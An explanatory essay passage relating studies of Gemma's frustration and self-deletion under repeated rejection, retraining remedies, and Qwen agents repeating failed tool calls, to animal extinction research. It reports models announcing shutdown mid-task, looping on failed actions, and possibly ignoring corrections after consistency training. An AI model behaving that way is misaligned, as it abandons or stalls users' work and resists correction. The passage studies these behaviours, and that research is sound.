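Shah and Africa kept telling Gemma that its answers were wrong, but in a friendlier way ("Great effort! You're getting closer!"). Frustration was lower in the early turns than with neutral rejections, and Gemma used the self-deletion command about a quarter as often on mathematics puzzles. However, the conversations that reached turn 20 ended with a higher average frustration score than those with neutral rejections. Shah and Africa compare this to a pressure cooker, with the friendly tone hiding the frustration until it breaks out more violently.

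A simpler explanation is that encouragement kept more of the highly frustrated conversations from ending early, which raised the average score. Under neutral rejection, 49% of the puzzle conversations had ended in self-deletion by turn 20, and these were probably among the most frustrated. Suppose that in both conditions 49 of 100 conversations would reach a score of 9 and the other 51 a score of 7. If all 49 end early, the remaining conversations average 7. If only 12 of the 49 end early under encouragement, the remaining conversations average about 7.8, although no conversation has become more frustrated. Running both versions without the self-deletion command would show which explanation is right.

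Therapists have tried something similar with people. In *Kind Extinction*, Tarbox, Tarbox and colleagues (2023) responded to unwanted behaviour with warmth and validation but still withheld the break or object it used to earn. The behaviour fell quickly and substantially, and alternative behaviour increased.

A therapist's warmth can itself be a reward, which is why Tarbox and colleagues describe it as a substitute reinforcer, but for Gemma the warm message was just another line of text. The message was also misleading, because it signalled that Gemma was close to solving a puzzle that had no solution. A behaviour analyst who wanted someone to stop trying would instead signal that the reward was unavailable.

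### Retraining Gemma

Changing the model's weights worked much better. Soligo and colleagues collected 280 pairs of responses to the same impossible puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, and used a method called direct preference optimisation. It trains the model to increase

log[π(calm)/π₀(calm)] − log[π(frustrated)/π₀(frustrated)],

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response and π₀ is the original model's probability. Making the calm response more likely increases this quantity, and so does making the frustrated one less likely.

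After one pass of training on the pairs, the share of responses scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training used only number puzzles, but frustration also fell on ordinary requests and in open-ended conversations where another model tried to provoke frustration. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests didn't drop, so the model hadn't simply learned to give up on hard problems.

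Training Gemma on calm responses alone didn't reduce frustration, but this may be because the training also made it wordier. On one set of puzzles, its average response grew from 447 words to 836, which left more room for emotional language. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that training also has to discourage the old response, as therapists do when they stop rewarding destructive behaviour.

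Shah and Africa had more success with calm examples. Their method, consistency training, used 1,868 conversations in which Gemma had become frustrated. They kept the rejections in the context and trained Gemma to give a different answer, usually the one it had written when shown the question in a new conversation. Total frustration over 20 turns fell by 86%, and no responses scored 5 or more for frustration at turn 20. Self-deletion disappeared on puzzles and fell to 1.6% on ordinary requests. A comparison model trained only on ordinary instructions improved somewhat but still used the self-deletion command.

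### Cause or expression?

Retraining could teach a model to write calmly without changing whatever drove the despair. Soligo and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they retrained only some of the model's layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the later ones are closest to its choice of words. Retraining only the layers from 40 onwards hardly helped, but retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as retraining all of them. Second, they measured how strongly the middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words. In frustrated conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and about 0.5 in the retrained one.

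This is fairly good evidence that the training changed more than the model's final choice of words. But the second measure still depends on a leaning towards emotional words, so it could miss a state that affects behaviour without making those words more likely, as sometimes happened with the "desperate" vector in Claude.

The retrained model also recovered poorly from distress. When Soligo and colleagues gave it a highly distressed response, paraphrased and cut off 200 tokens before the end, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. That was better than the original Gemma but about the same as the base model. The preference training seems to have stopped Gemma from starting distressed passages, but it still often continued them. About three-quarters of the training pairs came from the third turn of a conversation, so Gemma had seen few long spirals. Consistency training also used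 later turns, but Shah and Africa don't report the same recovery test.

Consistency training raises a different problem for stuck agents, because it teaches the model to answer as though nobody had rejected its earlier answers. In one conversation, after 13 rejections, the original Gemma announced that it was shutting itself down, while the retrained version calmly explained again why the ball in a well-known puzzle costs five cents. Repeating that answer made sense because it was correct, but the same repetition would have been perseveration if the answer had been wrong.

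Shah and Africa found no loss on tests of general knowledge and conversation, but those tests don't measure whether the model drops a wrong answer when someone corrects it. Other results suggest that the training made Gemma more resistant to pressure in some ways. It refused 87% of attempts to talk it into harmful answers, up from 49%. But it became more easily swayed by one kind of misleading argument, so the training didn't make it ignore its context in general.

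### Removing the failed command

Copying a failed call is a separate problem from despair and has its own remedy. Gumaan replaced the failed call in a small model's context with a short description of the error, such as a note that an argument was badly formatted. This removed 76% of the increase in the probability that the model would repeat the call. A note that the first attempt had failed, with no diagnosis, worked at least as well, so removing the call mattered more than explaining the error. Error messages that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely.

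The table shows the results of letting Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks. The blocking method prevented the model from writing any string that had already failed, without changing the context.

| Change | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description replaces the failed call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
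| Failed calls blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and blocking | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Failed step deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Neither the instruction nor the description used alone changed the number of repeats by more than chance could explain. Blocking clearly reduced repeats, and deleting the failed step clearly increased them. A clean restart should do less harm, though, when the model chooses its words with some randomness.

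None of the methods that removed or blocked the failed call helped the model solve more tasks. The instruction did, although it hardly affected repetition, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. Many of the model's errors were unrelated to repetition. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose where the software required a call. Gumaan also warns that an agent that stops repeating itself may keep trying new things for longer, and could do more damage than one that is stuck.

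In extinction, each press without food teaches the rat that pressing no longer brings food. Erasing its memory of those presses should bring the pressing back, so conditioning theory gives no reason to hide the failed call from an agent. A behaviour analyst would instead make the failure more noticeable, which means raising d in the momentum formula. Clearer messages barely helped the small models, though.

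Capaldi's theory is the closest parallel, since it holds that remembered failures can keep an animal going, but the animal has to remember that food was missing. In Gumaan's tests, the failed call had nearly the same effect when the context showed a success. Rats don't become more likely to press a lever merely because they can see a description of their last press.

### Which remedies work in the same way?

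Alternative reward works in animals by changing the rewards for their responses. The closest match for agents is rewarding them during training for saying they can't complete a task, followed by training them on a mix of possible and impossible tasks. Preference training is a partial match because it strengthens one response at the expense of another in the same situation. However, the developers choose both responses, and the model is not rewarded for anything it does. Consistency training has even less in common with reinforcement because it gives the model an answer to imitate.

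Reassurance, encouragement and help-request tools change a model's input while its weights stay fixed. They can have the same effects as an alternative reward, such as less distress or fewer wasted attempts, without reinforcing any behavior. Describing a failure without quoting the failed call has no counterpart in the animal treatments.

Even the closest match between animal and agent remedies may fail once the new behaviour is no longer rewarded. Suppose a developer trains an agent to admit defeat on impossible tasks, then stops rewarding it for doing so. Retrying and admitting defeat now both earn nothing, so the basic policy-gradient rule favours neither on average. The agent should therefore keep admitting defeat, whereas in most of the children's treatments the old behaviour returned when reward for the new one became scarce.

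If the agent started retrying again, the developer would need to check whether solvable tasks in the same training had caused this by rewarding persistence. The developer could test this by training a second copy of the agent on only impossible tasks once the credit ended. If that copy also started retrying again, that would be much better evidence of something like resurgence, because nothing in its training would have rewarded retrying.
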